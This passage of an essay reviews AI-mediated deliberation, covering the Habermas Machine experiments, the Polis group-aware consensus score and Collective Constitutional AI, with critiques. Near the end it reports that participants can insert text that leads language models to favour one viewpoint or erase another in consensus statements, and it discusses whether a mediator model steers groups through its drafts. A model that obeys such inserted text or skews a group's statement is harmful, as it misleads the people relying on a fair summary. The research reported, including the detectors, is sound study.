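The researchers used another language model to place each text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the position being discussed. From these placements, they calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements.

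Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the line and the minority's average 0.2. The first statement would be at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.63, and the revised one at about 0.58. The first statement weights the minority in proportion to its size, and the revised one gives it slightly more weight, probably because the people who object most to the first draft are those it represents least.

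Opinion still moved towards the majority overall, despite this influence over the text. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### A trial with a citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and considered nine issues, including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. Agreement within groups rose much as before.

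Because every group discussed the same issues, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit didn't change.

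The sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues admit that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

### Principles that opposed groups both accept

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes an online platform, also called Polis, for finding agreement without writing a joint statement. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The program sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, these groups help people see where others stand and what they have in common.

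Each statement gets a group-aware consensus score, which is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

Here *P*₁ is the probability that a random member of the first group agrees with the statement, *P*₂ is the corresponding probability for the second group, and so on. The program has to estimate these probabilities because most people vote on only some of the statements.

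If 90% of one group and 30% of another accept a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 60% of each group accepts scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the first group were twice as large as the second, an ordinary vote would rank the first statement higher, because 70% of all participants would accept it and only 60% would accept the second.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score to choose principles for a language model. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

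The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training could not meet, which left 275. The program found two opinion groups. To match the length of Anthropic's existing list of principles, the researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed, or if everyone in one group and just over 72% of the other did.

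*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, because the score protects a minority only if the program recognises it as a separate opinion group. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each of the two opinion groups, a statement that all of them rejected could still score about 0.9.

### Training a model on the public's principles

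The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares pairs of responses against a constitution, or set of written principles, and further training favours the responses it picks. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

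About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
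| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The reduction in bias is the clearest benefit. Raters also compared how harmless the models were, and the difference was barely significant. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

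The model with the public's constitution matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than repeat their own views.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask the public what to do when principles conflict, and left those trade-offs to the model. A chatbot might have to choose between being honest and being kind, and people who accept both principles can still disagree about which should come first.

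### Agreeing on words or on what to do

The same gap can appear in a mediated group. Suppose the old woman's five relatives discuss whether the care robot should ring the nurse when she misses a tablet. Two want it always to ring, two want it never to ring, and the fifth prefers the statement "The robot should respect her privacy and keep her safe", which the other four rank second. That statement beats both "always ring" and "never ring" by three to two, so the Schulze method picks it. All five might endorse it even though it doesn't specify whether the robot should ring.

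The same rule can pick a specific statement over a vague one. It would have picked "Ring only if she misses her anti-clotting drug" if the program had also drafted that statement and most of the relatives had preferred it to each of the other three. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model drafts a workable compromise. Judges found the machine's statements more informative than human ones, which gives some reason for optimism about small groups.

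Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that seeking broad endorsement in larger groups might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. The researchers have not tested this, and bland statements from the tables could become even blander as the program combines them.

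They also reply that the machine is meant to find common ground, which they define as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and not to make binding decisions. A useful statement could even record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, so that people can vote on or negotiate the rest. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a high rate of endorsement is not evidence that a group is ready to act.

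It is also unclear how much of the agreement is consensus in Zanetti's sense. In one of the 2024 experiments, participants said in two thirds of rounds that the group's statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. In the other third, they preferred their original opinion, so those who endorsed the group's statement may have been compromising.

Some critics reject agreement as the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of the agreement such a machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he points out that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should be structured to reach consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as proof that it had worked.

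That is only partly fair. The researchers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change people's positions, so the convergence was a separate finding. But the convergence would count as a success only if the groups moved to a better position, or at least had good reasons to converge, and the experiments didn't measure either.

### Can the mediator steer the group?

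A mediator that writes every draft has considerable power, because nobody can vote for a statement it never produces. The designers prevented exact duplicates but took no other special steps to make the drafts represent a range of views. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the model that predicts people's votes could be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misreport their votes. They suggest showing people the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

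For the citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant. They conclude that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts in opinion. The result gives some support to this conclusion, but a test with so few groups could have missed a small effect. The test also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, so it couldn't detect a statement that gave one side's best argument and the other side's worst.

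Participants can also steer the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that people can insert text designed to make off-the-shelf language models favour one viewpoint, erase another or change the subject when writing a consensus statement. The models were especially vulnerable when opinion was evenly balanced and when the inserted text read like a rational instruction. A combination of safeguards, including a detector for such text, substantially reduced the problem. The Habermas Machine's simulated election might offer some protection, because a draft that served only one person should rank low for everyone else, but the attacks on off-the-shelf models did not test this.

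A participant can also exaggerate. The designers acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and they call for tests with people who try to manipulate it. Their own participants had little reason to try, since no real policy depended on the result.

### What people lose by not talking

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design simplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. Participants write, rank and criticise, but never have to answer the person they disagree with.

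Tessler and colleagues, who designed the mediator, present keeping participants apart as partly an advantage. People who write in private may be more honest, and nobody can dominate the discussion. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the designers accept that people who don't meet may fail to build trust and empathy, and that a policy everyone supports on paper can fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust one another. They leave open whether online deliberation needs these relationships.

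Some evidence suggests that participants miss contact with one another. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of how people judge the legitimacy of group decisions, some participants felt heard after an interview, but others regretted that they couldn't exchange experiences, particularly on sensitive topics such as affirmative action. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a report by the British think tank Demos, describes its trial in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed adult social care online. They could see one another at first, but part of the discussion was audio only. Several said they would have preferred to keep the video, and the audio format didn't seem to be what encouraged people to speak up.

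Neither study tested the Habermas Machine, and independent researchers do not appear to have repeated its main experiments. The most useful next test would compare it with groups that talk to one another, with and without a professional mediator, and check some months later whether people still supported what they had agreed to.

Governments already use AI in public consultations, though mostly for more modest tasks than mediation. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), the most common uses include sorting large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. In 2024, more than 18,000 people in Finland took part in a national consultation through Polis.

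An AI system can also support a conversation without replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people think through a policy with an AI system before discussing it with one another. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants have limited time to read and reply. A busy relative could send a representative to the discussion about the care robot. But she would not have read what the others wrote, so she would have less reason to change her mind or to accept a result she disliked.
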